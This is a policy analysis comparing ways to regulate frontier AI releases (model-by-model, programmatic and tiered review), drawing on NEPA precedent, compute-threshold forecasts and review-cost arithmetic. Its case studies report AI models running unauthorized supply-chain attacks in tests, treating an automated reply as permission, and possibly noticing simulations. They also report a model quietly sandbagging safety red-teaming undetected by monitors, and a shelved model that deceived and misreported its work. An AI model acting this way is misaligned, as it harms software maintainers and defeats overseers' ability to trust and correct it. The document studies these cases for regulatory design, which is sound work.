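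In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval.

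AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra may have noticed signs that the scenario was fake and behaved differently as a result. The filters were also off, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often customers would see such an attack. They are better evidence that Astra and Sol differ than of how dangerous either is in use.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In one set of results, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software security company Socket. Socket notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent findings, although the system card included them. Both sets of results could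 be correct because the scenarios differed, but they would lead a reviewer to different conclusions about whether Astra was an improvement.

A release reviewer would have learned of the problem before launch. AISI more or less filled that role, since it tested Astra before release and OpenAI published independent findings of this kind in the system card, but it had no power to decide anything. Under a release mandate, the reviewer would also have decided whether Astra's filters were strong enough to make up for its behavior.

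A program reviewer who inspected OpenAI in June could have studied Sol and older models, but could not have predicted that Astra's rate would be more than four times as high. The same company produced both models under the same safety framework. The reviewer could have learned of the higher rate by reading Astra's test results as they came in, but that amounts to reviewing the model.

The tiered reviewer would also have caught it, but mostly because of Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. Fortune reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, so any sensible limit would have sent it to a full review. On behavior alone, the outcome would have depended on whose test the regulator used, because Astra would have passed with OpenAI's figures and failed with AISI's.

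Even careful testing before launch misses some problems. In November, OpenAI found that Astra had quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

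On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, and in some it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

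Just afterward, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that it failed 4.3 percent of a safety stress test for computer use, compared with 17.4 percent for GPT-6 Sol, and tried to get around warnings in 23.5 percent of cases, compared with 64.4 percent. The article gives still lower rates for "Astra", apparently meaning the released GPT-6 Astra and not its shelved successor. Within one round of OpenAI's updates, the Sol line had improved on these tests while the Astra line had got worse at staying in scope and reporting honestly, so a single verdict on the company's program would have been wrong for one of them.

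If OpenAI had gone ahead with the launch, a release reviewer would have received GPT-6.1 Astra in September and could have refused it. But OpenAI chose to withdraw the model, which left a release reviewer nothing to decide. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the model's base and train it further for later GPT-6 models. A release reviewer would not have seen that work, but a program reviewer could have asked who was still using the model, under what controls, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, was developed from it.

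The program reviewer would also have learned that OpenAI's release process can work, because the company gave up a launch over its own test results. One case doesn't establish that the process always works, particularly since OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny in September.

The tiered reviewer could have missed the reason OpenAI held the model back. The six-item checklist applied to Alder and Birch doesn't cover whether a model is honest or stays in scope. An update to an already reviewed flagship might therefore have met all six limits and received only the short review, which would have checked the filters. A reliance test also needs behavioral limits, such as a maximum rate of false reports about completed work.

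### A jump on a harder test

AISI later compared OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network it had built with the security company SpecterOps. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

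The test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, was responding to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The difference between Sol and the two Astras is still hard to dismiss, because no model before the Astras had shown this kind of experimental problem-solving on AISI's ranges.

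A program reviewer with only Sol's results would have recorded failure in every run and might have concluded that OpenAI's models could not complete the test. The release reviewer would have had the right model but might not have had the right test. AISI published the Zero Energy results on December 1, long after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and about two weeks after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. AISI had expected the test to remain useful for much longer. A tiered reviewer would have needed a test this hard in the initial screening.

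### Smaller firms and open weights

All these incidents involved two of the largest developers, which any of the three approaches would cover. The approaches might not all cover a smaller firm that publishes a capable model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so AISI's results with safeguards off better indicate what an equally capable open-weight model would do for an attacker than what Astra does for ordinary customers.

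How serious this gap is depends on how far such firms trail the leaders. Suppose a firm that spends $200 million a year is six months behind and matches the September 2026 version of Astra in March 2027. A $1 billion spending trigger would not cover the firm, so the program and tiered reviewers might first hear of the model when it was already on thousands of computers. A release reviewer with a capability trigger or a low compute threshold could see the model before then, but only if the firm was within the law's jurisdiction.

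Reviewing the leaders would still give some protection by warning defenders what is coming. With a lag of six months, a finding about Astra would give hospitals and banks about that long to prepare before a similar model was available without safeguards, and a three-month lag would halve that time. A government laboratory could also test open-weight models without anyone's permission as soon as they appear, but by then it could only warn people.

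### Coverage by type of risk

The table's row on security rests more on argument than on events, because the 2026 incidents involved hacking by models, not theft from a developer. For the row on cumulative effects, there is some evidence that incidents form a pattern. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically and investigate the worst.

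The ratings are judgments based on the assumptions that the release reviewer's mandate begins shortly before launch and that the other two depend on a spending trigger.

| Risk | Model-by-model review | Program review | Tiered review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | Good: the reviewer tests the new model itself, if a hard enough test exists | Poor: Sol's failures gave no warning of Astra's success | Good if the screening test is hard enough to show the jump |
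| Misbehavior by a model | Good: AISI found Astra's attacks before launch, though some faults appear only in use | Partial: training records and incidents show trends, but Sol and Astra behaved differently | Good only if the reliance test includes honesty and staying in scope |
| Testing practice | Poor: the reviewer sees the scores and may never see the test environment | Good: one check of Anthropic's test machines could have exposed a fault affecting three models | Good if the first tier includes contractors; otherwise later reviews inherit the fault |
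| Security against theft | Poor: testing a model does not show who could steal it | Good: the examiner can inspect access rules and staff vetting directly | Good: later reviews can reuse the findings until the arrangements change |
| Internal deployment | Poor: OpenAI would never have submitted its research model | Good: the mandate includes models that the company never sells | Good: the form comes before internal use, though trouble can start in training |
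| Combinations of models | Poor: a test of Sol alone would not show what it did with other agents' discoveries | Partial: the examiner knows which models exist but has to test them together | Partial: the form would have to list the other models that the new one will work with |
| Cumulative effects | Poor: each review covers one model and can treat a repeated fault as an isolated one | Good within one company; the regulator has to compare companies to see more | Good within one company, and the model forms add evidence between inspections |
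| Small developers | Partial: a capability trigger can cover them if they are known and within reach of the law | Poor: the spending trigger leaves them out | Poor: they have no program review to rely on, and the same trigger leaves them out |

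## How much work each approach makes

A review takes time from three groups. The developer's staff answer questions and write documents while a product's release is on hold. The reviewer's experts, who are scarce, run the tests and inspections. Journalists, researchers and other outsiders must read the results if they want to know whether the system works. A scheme can save time for one group and take more from another, so a single total can be misleading.

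### How many models there are to review

How much work model-by-model review takes depends mainly on how many models a law covers. In October 2025, just after California enacted SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Forecasters expected that number to grow quickly. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 24 models above 10²⁶ and 77 above 10²⁵, the EU threshold, by the end of 2026. By the end of 2028, they expected between 103 and 306 above the EU threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, forecasts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80.

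There seems to be no reliable count for 2026 to check these forecasts against. Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but its 33 entries end in mid-2025. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models belonged on the list, partly because developers had disclosed too little. Its estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Without the developers' own records, a regulator would often not know which models the law covered.

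The definition of a model matters as much as the threshold. Epoch AI counts new training runs rather than products, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. A statute could easily count them as two. SB 53's compute figure includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a new version of a model already above the threshold is also above it.

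OpenAI's releases show how large the difference can be. Between the summer and mid-November of 2026, the company released at least five models, or about one a month: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, it would release about a dozen a year. Some of the five may share a training run, because OpenAI planned to reuse the base of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for later GPT-6 models. Epoch AI's projection implies about 20 new notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP worldwide during 2026. If the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the frontier had trained all of them, each would have trained two to four on average.

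A large developer might have to submit three models a year or twelve, depending on how the law defines a new model. Requiring submission before internal use would raise the number further. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that two models with the same base often behave alike, so reviewing both may be redundant. It suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead, but leaves the practical details to others.

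The compute trigger also creates reporting work. Casper and colleagues would require an itemized, auditable report covering discarded training branches and any larger model that helped to train the new one. They would allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical. A company-wide trigger would spare the developer most of this accounting for later models.

Raising the threshold as training runs grow would keep the number of reviews down. In its median scenario, Epoch AI expects 235 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2030, but only about 11 a year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. However, as with any higher threshold, some dangerous models would escape review.

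### When tiering saves work

A simple formula shows what tiering has to achieve to pay for itself. Suppose a full review of one model takes F days of expert work, a screening test with a short review takes L, and a program review takes P. During the life of one program review, the developer presents n models. A share s of them fail the screening and need a full review as well. The totals are:

model-by-model review = nF

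tiered review = P + n(L + sF)

Tiering takes less work when

P < n((1 − s)F − L)

The right-hand side is the work that the lighter reviews save. Each model that passes avoids a full review, but every model needs a screening. The Council on Environmental Quality described much the same condition in its 2014 guidance, warning that a programmatic review might not be cost-effective if it took substantially more effort than it saved later, or if its lifespan was limited.

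This example uses invented figures of 100 days for F, 20 for L and 400 for P. F equals five specialists working for 20 business days, the period the EU code treats as appropriate for full tests of most risks. That may be low for a flagship model, since outside and in-house testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards alone, and even 2,000 hours is 250 eight-hour days.

| Models during the program review's life | Model-by-model review | Tiered review, a quarter fail screening | Tiered review, half fail screening |
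|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 days | 580 days | 680 days |
| 8 | 800 days | 760 days | 960 days |
| 12 | 1,200 days | 940 days | 1,240 days |
| 16 | 1,600 days | 1,120 days | 1,520 days |

With eight models, the two approaches take the same amount of work when 30 percent of the models fail. With four, tiering takes more work even if every model passes, because the program review and four screenings add up to 480 days. If 80 percent or more of the models fail, tiering saves no work, however many models there are.

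Which approach makes less work depends heavily on how the law defines a model. If a program review lasts a year, tiering makes much more work than program review for a developer that submits three models, but it can make less for one that submits twelve. Many of the nine additional models would be small variants that the regulator wouldn't have to review under a narrower definition. Part of the work that tiering appears to save therefore exists only because the definition is broad.

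The share of models that fail the screening is just as important, and a careful regulator would not let it get very low. If every new generation needed a full review, two of the five OpenAI releases, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, would have needed one. At that rate, tiering breaks even at ten models. With twelve, it takes 1,120 days instead of 1,200. If the regulator also gave one randomly chosen passing model a full review to check the screening, the extra 100 days would exceed the 80-day saving.

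Some features of a real scheme would favor tiering more than the formula does. For example, the full review of a model that fails the screening could still use some of the program findings, as with the invented model Birch. If that review then took 80 days instead of 100, the break-even share for eight models would rise from 30 to 37.5 percent.

A government may also want the program review to examine security and internal deployment. If it would carry out that review anyway, it only has to choose between a full review and a screening for each later model. On the same figures, screening would save work as long as fewer than 80 percent of models failed it. This is a better argument for tiering than the savings in the table, which depend on a high n and a low s.

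A program review with no model reviews would take 400 days however many models a developer releases. This is the fewest days of any option for a developer with more than four models, but nobody would test new models.

### Waiting time and scarce experts

The developer cares about the delay before each launch as well as the total work. Suppose the same team of five does every review, so that a screening takes four working days and a full review takes 20. Under model-by-model review, every launch waits 20 days. Under tiered review, a model that passes the screening waits four days, and one that fails waits 24. If half the models fail, the average wait is 14 days.

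Tiering can therefore speed up the average launch even when it makes more work for the government. With eight models and half failing, the reviewers would spend 960 days instead of 800, but the average launch would come six working days earlier. A developer with many small updates would have good reason to support tiering. But its flagship model would wait slightly longer than under model-by-model review, and flagships are probably the launches it most wants to hurry. The program review would also occupy the team for 80 working days, or about four months, which could delay the first launch unless the law allowed a separate full review in the meantime.

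The reviewer's experts are not interchangeable. A program review needs people who can audit a company's security and management, while model tests need people who know how to attack a computer network or assess dangerous biology. If testers are in shortest supply, the approaches should be compared by how much of the testers' time they use. With eight models and a quarter failing, the model reviews under tiering would use 360 days of that time instead of 800. The real saving would be smaller, because the program examiner should also repeat some of the developer's old tests.

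The European Union's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies as enforcement began in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. At 220 working days each, they could supply 8,360 days a year, enough for about 83 full reviews at the invented rate. In practice they could do far fewer, because the office's duties range from hacking risks to the labeling of fake images. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcement work, but the panel's size does not show how much time its members can give.

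Some of the work repeats for each model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the systemic-risk condition, or when it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the condition holds, and the developer can argue that the model should not count as a systemic risk. An official has to read each of those arguments. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, up to 77 models could be above the EU threshold by the end of 2026.

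The AI Office has begun with written questions, which suit a short-staffed regulator because they take less staff time than tests and the companies do most of the writing. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers about a model are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. However, officials start with the companies' own descriptions, which will leave out any danger a company has missed.

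### What the public has to read

The training-data summaries also show how much effort outsiders need just to find out what exists. By August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, had found 39 public summaries, assessed 38 of them and concluded that about 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The requirement applies to general-purpose models of all kinds, not just those at the frontier, but it is modest, and a summary of training data is easier to judge than an argument that a model's safeguards will hold.

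Model-by-model review would give the public one self-contained document for each model. A reader interested in a single model would need only that document. Anyone following a developer with a dozen releases a year would have to read a dozen largely repetitive reports and work out what had changed.

Tiering would remove the repetition but make each short review harder to understand alone. A reader would have to find the program decision, identify the findings that the new model's review relies on and check for later amendments. Federal agencies had this problem under NEPA. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, a task force concluded in 2003 that the public may not understand how much a broad decision settles, or realize that later documents will provide the details.

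An AI regulator could reduce the work by publishing one page for each developer that lists every current finding, its date and the models that rely on it. Maintaining the page would take little extra work because the regulator would need the same list to decide whether a new model qualified for a short review.

### What the Western Solar Plan saved

The clearest NEPA evidence for tiering comes from solar power. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal government's land, prepared a programmatic statement called the Western Solar Plan. The plan identified 17 zones in six western states with strong sunlight and relatively few environmental conflicts, and the bureau later added two more. Projects inside a zone could rely on the analysis already done for the plan and get a faster review.

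In June 2015, the government approved the first three projects in a solar energy zone, at Dry Lake near Las Vegas, with a combined capacity of 440 megawatts. The Interior Department (2015) announced that the reviews had taken less than ten months, less than half as long as project-by-project reviews. The Wilderness Society's *Solar project permitting time cut in half when inside Solar Energy Zone* gives averages of 9.7 months for these three projects and 20.4 months for earlier solar projects on BLM land.

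Developers also got more certainty. The bureau published its plan for offsetting environmental damage at Dry Lake in April 2014, two months before it auctioned the land, so bidders could include those costs in their offers. Published limits would similarly let an AI developer estimate, before training a model, whether that model would need a full review.

The savings of 10.7 months for each project, or about 32 months for all three, look large, but they measure waiting time rather than staff work. The programmatic statement also took work to prepare, which The Wilderness Society describes as several years of planning by scientists, conservationists, developers and land managers. Updating the plan was slow as well. The Bureau of Land Management began the update in December 2022, according to E&E News, and its *Interior Department finalizes framework for future of solar development on public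 lands* dates the proposed new plan to August 2024, 20 months later. A protest period and a review by state governors followed before the final decision.

The comparison also overstates what tiering itself achieved. The bureau chose the zones because it expected few conflicts there, so projects in them might have gone faster under any procedure. The earlier average of 20.4 months is also flawed because it covers the first large solar plants the government ever approved on public land, when its staff had little experience. It had approved none before Barack Obama became president in 2009. Neither organization reporting the result was neutral, since the Interior Department ran the program and the Wilderness Society, a conservation group, was urging the government to extend it.

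Later projects do not settle whether tiering allows a shorter document. The bureau prepared an environmental assessment for Dry Lake East, a 200-megawatt solar plant, and a longer impact statement for the 400-megawatt Rough Hat Clark project, according to the Interior Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Significant Progress to Catalyze Solar Energy Development*. Canary Media's *Nevada solar-plus-storage project gets green light to use public land* reports that Dry Lake East is inside a zone, which is consistent with tiering having shortened its review. But Dry Lake East is also half the size of Rough Hat Clark, and might have needed only an assessment even without tiering.

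National averages would be a better test, but no one has good ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building a Comprehensive NEPA Database to Facilitate Innovation* calls even the average length of a NEPA analysis elusive. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office could not determine how many reviews agencies did each year. The federation cites an estimate that 1 percent of NEPA analyses are full impact statements, 5 percent are assessments and 94 percent are categorical exclusions. Even with reliable times for each type of review, the comparison would be unfair, because agencies write full statements for their most complex and contentious projects.

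An AI regulator that compared its average short review with its average full review would greatly overestimate how much work tiering saves. The models that pass the screening will mostly be cheaper versions and small updates, which would have been quick to review anyway. A fairer measure would compare the total staff time spent on all of one developer's models, including the program review and the screenings, with an estimate of the time that separate reviews of the same models would have taken.

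According to the Council on Environmental Quality, the 2003 task force found that the agencies with the most specific programmatic documents had the most trouble keeping them relevant. This led some agencies and members of the public to conclude that preparing them was not cost-effective. These conclusions are evidence of dissatisfaction rather than measurements of cost, but it is plausible that more specific documents are harder to keep relevant. In the formula, a more specific program review can lower the share of models that need a full review, because it answers more questions in advance. But it also takes longer to write and may need renewal sooner, so the work of writing it is spread over fewer models.

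Suppose the examiner spends an extra 200 days on detail, and the share of models that fail the screening drops from 25 to 10 percent. With eight models, the lower failure rate saves only 120 days, so the total rises from 760 days to 840. If the added detail also goes out of date after six models, tiering takes 780 days for those six, compared with 600 for separate reviews. An examiner should therefore be specific about things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, and leave the rest to the model reviews.

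### Whether impact assessments burden the wrong people

Dean Ball argues against using impact assessments to regulate frontier AI in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He objects to the kind in Colorado's SB 205 and similar proposals in other states, which require businesses that develop or use AI to consider in advance how it might discriminate against protected groups.

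Ball accepts that this makes some sense for a bank that builds a simple model to predict who will repay a loan. The model makes one kind of decision, and the bank's old records may reflect discrimination. His counterexample is a dentist who asks a general-purpose model to help with paperwork. Within a minute, the model redesigns her office procedures and proposes a new pricing system. Because the new prices could affect protected groups, she probably has to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan. She would have to describe the model's purpose and uses before she had enough experience with it to know them.

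Ball expects such rules, multiplied across hundreds of thousands of businesses, to make companies centralize their decisions about AI, watch their employees more closely and avoid changing plans once the paperwork is done. This would slow adoption and reduce its benefits. One reader replied that a dentist who let a system she didn't understand remake her business would be acting irresponsibly, and that having no required checks also seemed bad. The reader makes a fair point about the dentist but does not show that a written assessment would help her understand the system.

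The objection about who bears the burden is weak against reviews of a few large developers, because the dentist would file nothing. If 200,000 businesses each spent one day on an assessment, the total would be 200,000 days. Eight full reviews at each of ten developers would take reviewers 8,000 days, at the invented rate of 100 days per review. Even if the developers' own staff spent ten times as long as the reviewers, the total would be 88,000 days. Ball later wrote with Ramakrishnan in favor of rules aimed at a small number of large frontier companies. The dentist would still bear some of the burden indirectly, through higher prices or a later launch.

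His point about unpredictable uses also applies to developers. OpenAI cannot list everything customers will do with a new model any better than the dentist can, and a law that required it to assess every possible effect would produce long documents of little value. NEPA's broad duty to study significant effects is therefore a poor model. A review limited to a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would cover questions that the developer's staff can answer by testing the model.

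His warning about fixed plans also applies, especially to program review. If every change to a safety practice meant new paperwork, a developer might keep a weak safeguard instead of replacing it with a better one. The law could let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and notify the regulator afterward, and require advance review only for changes that might weaken protection. Changes that strengthen some protections but weaken others, such as a new filter that blocks more cyberattacks but misses more requests about biology, would still need a reviewer's time.

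## How quickly a program review goes out of date

Under NEPA, an agency can rely on a programmatic document's analysis in later reviews for five years without checking it again, unless there are substantial new circumstances or information about how serious the harmful effects are. After five years, the agency must reevaluate the analysis and the assumptions behind it before relying on it again. The rule covers only documents that people could have challenged in court.

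A program review therefore doesn't automatically expire after five years. New facts can end reliance on it in the first month, or it can last for decades if it keeps passing its reevaluations. The Energy Department's 1995 statement on spent nuclear fuel was 17 years old when the department last decided that it needed no supplement. A program review of an AI developer would cover some things that change about as slowly as nuclear waste and others that change every few months.

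### From five years towards ten

The five-year figure is older than the 2023 statute. In its 2014 guidance, the Council on Environmental Quality set no fixed lifespan. It told agencies to estimate at the outset how long they would use a review, to work out what might make it stale, and to tell the public their criteria. It also cited its own older rule of thumb, that an agency should carefully reexamine a statement on an ongoing program once the statement is more than five years old. (The memorandum actually quotes the rule as covering statements "no more than 5 years old", which must be a slip, because that would exempt the oldest ones.)

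Courts objected to stale documents before Congress set a time limit. In *League of Wilderness Defenders v. Marquis-Brong* (2003), a federal court in Oregon refused to let an agency tier to an outdated programmatic statement.

The statute leaves its two main terms undefined, as staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out. Nobody can tell from the text how a check for "substantial new circumstances" differs from a "reevaluation". The staff recommended keeping their own practice, which ignores the document's age. Whenever they rely on the generic statement for reactor license renewals, they look for new and significant information, and they do a site-specific analysis if a generic conclusion no longer holds. Three kinds of information count:

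- a significant environmental issue that the statement never considered;
- facts that give a seriously different picture of the consequences;
- a new activity or feature of the plant that could affect the environment in a way, or to a degree, that nobody had recognized.

An AI regulator could use nearly the same list: a danger the program review never covered, evidence that a known danger is much worse than previously thought, and a new feature of the developer's work, such as a different training method.

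Congress has meanwhile been moving to let agencies rely on program reviews for longer. Bipartisan Policy Center's *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments* (2025) shows the SPEED Act changing both five-year periods to ten. The bill would also have excused agencies from considering research that came out after they received an application or announced a review, whichever came first. For a project with an applicant, an agency could have amended a finished document only if a court ordered it to or the applicant agreed. The version the House passed in December 2025 kept this last restriction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026).

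The SPEED Act did not become law under its own name. In November 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) describes the House's earlier bill as a more limited version of the Senate's. The Senate bill's sponsors had said it contained provisions from the House bills, according to National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026). The House approved the Senate bill on December 1, and The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records that President Trump signed it on December 3.

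As introduced on September 30, this bill also extended the five-year period to ten, with the same exception for substantial new circumstances (National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026)). But senators amended the bill in the week they passed it (National Law Review's *Federal Bipartisan Permitting Legislation Expected to Clear Senate Today* (2026)), so the ten-year term still needs to be checked against the enacted text. Limits on reversing decisions seem to have stayed in the bill. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that some Democrats criticized language preventing future administrations from revoking permits granted by earlier ones.

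These changes would do harm in an AI law, because an examiner could disregard a discovery made halfway through the review, and a regulator would need the developer's consent to correct a finding about the developer. They make some sense for a pipeline, because its owner relies on the permit to borrow money and the river it crosses will probably look much the same in eight years.

### What a doubling time does to a limit

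The checklist for Alder and Birch measured autonomy by the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, which METR calls its time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave time horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. At that rate, the time horizon doubles every 3.7 months. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. If the Opus 4.5 figure fell by the full 20 percent and the Sonnet figure did not change, the doubling time would be 4.3 months.

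Other estimates vary. METR's January table puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while its average from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. Anthropic and AISI have since arrived at about four months, although AISI's figure is for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The choice makes a large difference over a long period:

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | In one year | In five years |
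|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 380-fold |
| Four months | 1.7-fold | 8-fold | 33,000-fold |
| 89 days | 2-fold | 17-fold | 1.5 million-fold |

The last column shows only that a five-year term, which suits forests and fuel storage, cannot be applied to anything that depends on what models can do. It is not a forecast, since multiplying a 16-hour horizon by 33,000 gives tasks that would take a skilled person about 260 working years, and nobody could build a test from such tasks.

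The same arithmetic gives the life of a limit in a program review. If the doubling time is T, then

time until a model reaches the limit = T × log₂(limit ÷ present level)

With a four-month doubling time, NASA's margin of 25 percent would last about five and a half weeks. A limit at twice the present level would last four months, and one meant to last a year would have to be eight times the present level. The regulator can set any limit, but it is justified only if the examiner has grounds to think the developer's safeguards would hold against a model that autonomous. Letting human experts help the current model, as in the cyberattack example earlier, might simulate a somewhat better model, but it is hard to see how it could simulate one with eight times the horizon.

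A review also goes out of date while the examiner is writing it. The hypothetical program review of 400 expert days would take a team of five about 16 weeks. If the horizon doubles every four months, it almost doubles in that time. The period of reliance should therefore start on the date of the evidence, not the date of the decision.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks cannot measure reliably above that level. The 40-hour limit in the Alder and Birch example would be unenforceable with those tasks, because a regulator could not tell a 30-hour model from a 90-hour one. The tasks are also mostly about software, so a long time horizon is weak evidence about a model's abilities in biology.

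Progress looks less dramatic on a second measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It looks more like a straight line, at about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and o1 about 142 in December 2024, a gain of roughly 16 points in 21 months. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a similar gain in 13 months. An index point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger, just as a doubled horizon doesn't mean doubled risk. Still, neither measure is a reason to expect this winter's best model to resemble last winter's.

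The leader on Epoch AI's index also changes often, staying at the top for a median of about seven weeks. An examiner could easily see two changes of leader during a 16-week program review. These changes matter for a law that defines a frontier model by comparison with the best available one, but they matter less for a review of one company, since a rival's release does not alter what happens inside that company.

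### The cyber category that changed in seven months

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, it named Astra its first Critical model, 208 days after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch.

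The category recorded in a yearly program review that finished in February would have been wrong by September, five months before the next review. The error would have mattered because, under the framework as OpenAI revised it in 2025, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. An examiner who had looked only at OpenAI's release controls would not have checked the safeguards needed during development.

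NEPA's exception for new circumstances would have covered this case, because a move to the top risk level is substantial new information. But someone has to invoke the exception. In February, OpenAI chose the higher category before it had proof, and in August it again announced its doubts early. A developer that waited for certainty could have kept the old category and the old review for longer.

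For a fast-moving developer, the exception might apply nearly every quarter. The five-year term would then have no effect, and the law would in practice require a check at every use, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule does.

### Whether a company's practices change more slowly

Defenders of program review can accept all of this and reply that the first tier is supposed to cover security, governance and testing practice, and leave capabilities to the model reviews. A data center's locks, for example, do not weaken when a model gets better at mathematics. If a company's practices stay the same for years, most of its program review could remain accurate for that long.

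The developers' own safety frameworks offer a rough test, because each version has a date.

| Safety framework | Versions | Approximate months between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023, October 2024, March 2025, May 2025, February 2026 | 13, 5.5, 1.5, 9.5 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023, April 2025 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 | 8.5, 7.5 |

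The median of these seven intervals is eight and a half months, about twice the four-month doubling time. This supports the defenders' argument, but less strongly than they need. Only two of the seven versions lasted more than a year, and the longest lasted 16 months.

The revisions also changed the parts that are meant to be stable. OpenAI's 2025 version cut the number of risk levels from four to two. Google DeepMind's second version added recommended security levels for model weights, and its third added harmful manipulation as a risk. Anthropic's May 2025 revision narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security standards had to withstand, and its February 2026 rewrite dropped a commitment to pause. A program examiner would have had to re-examine the program after any of these changes.

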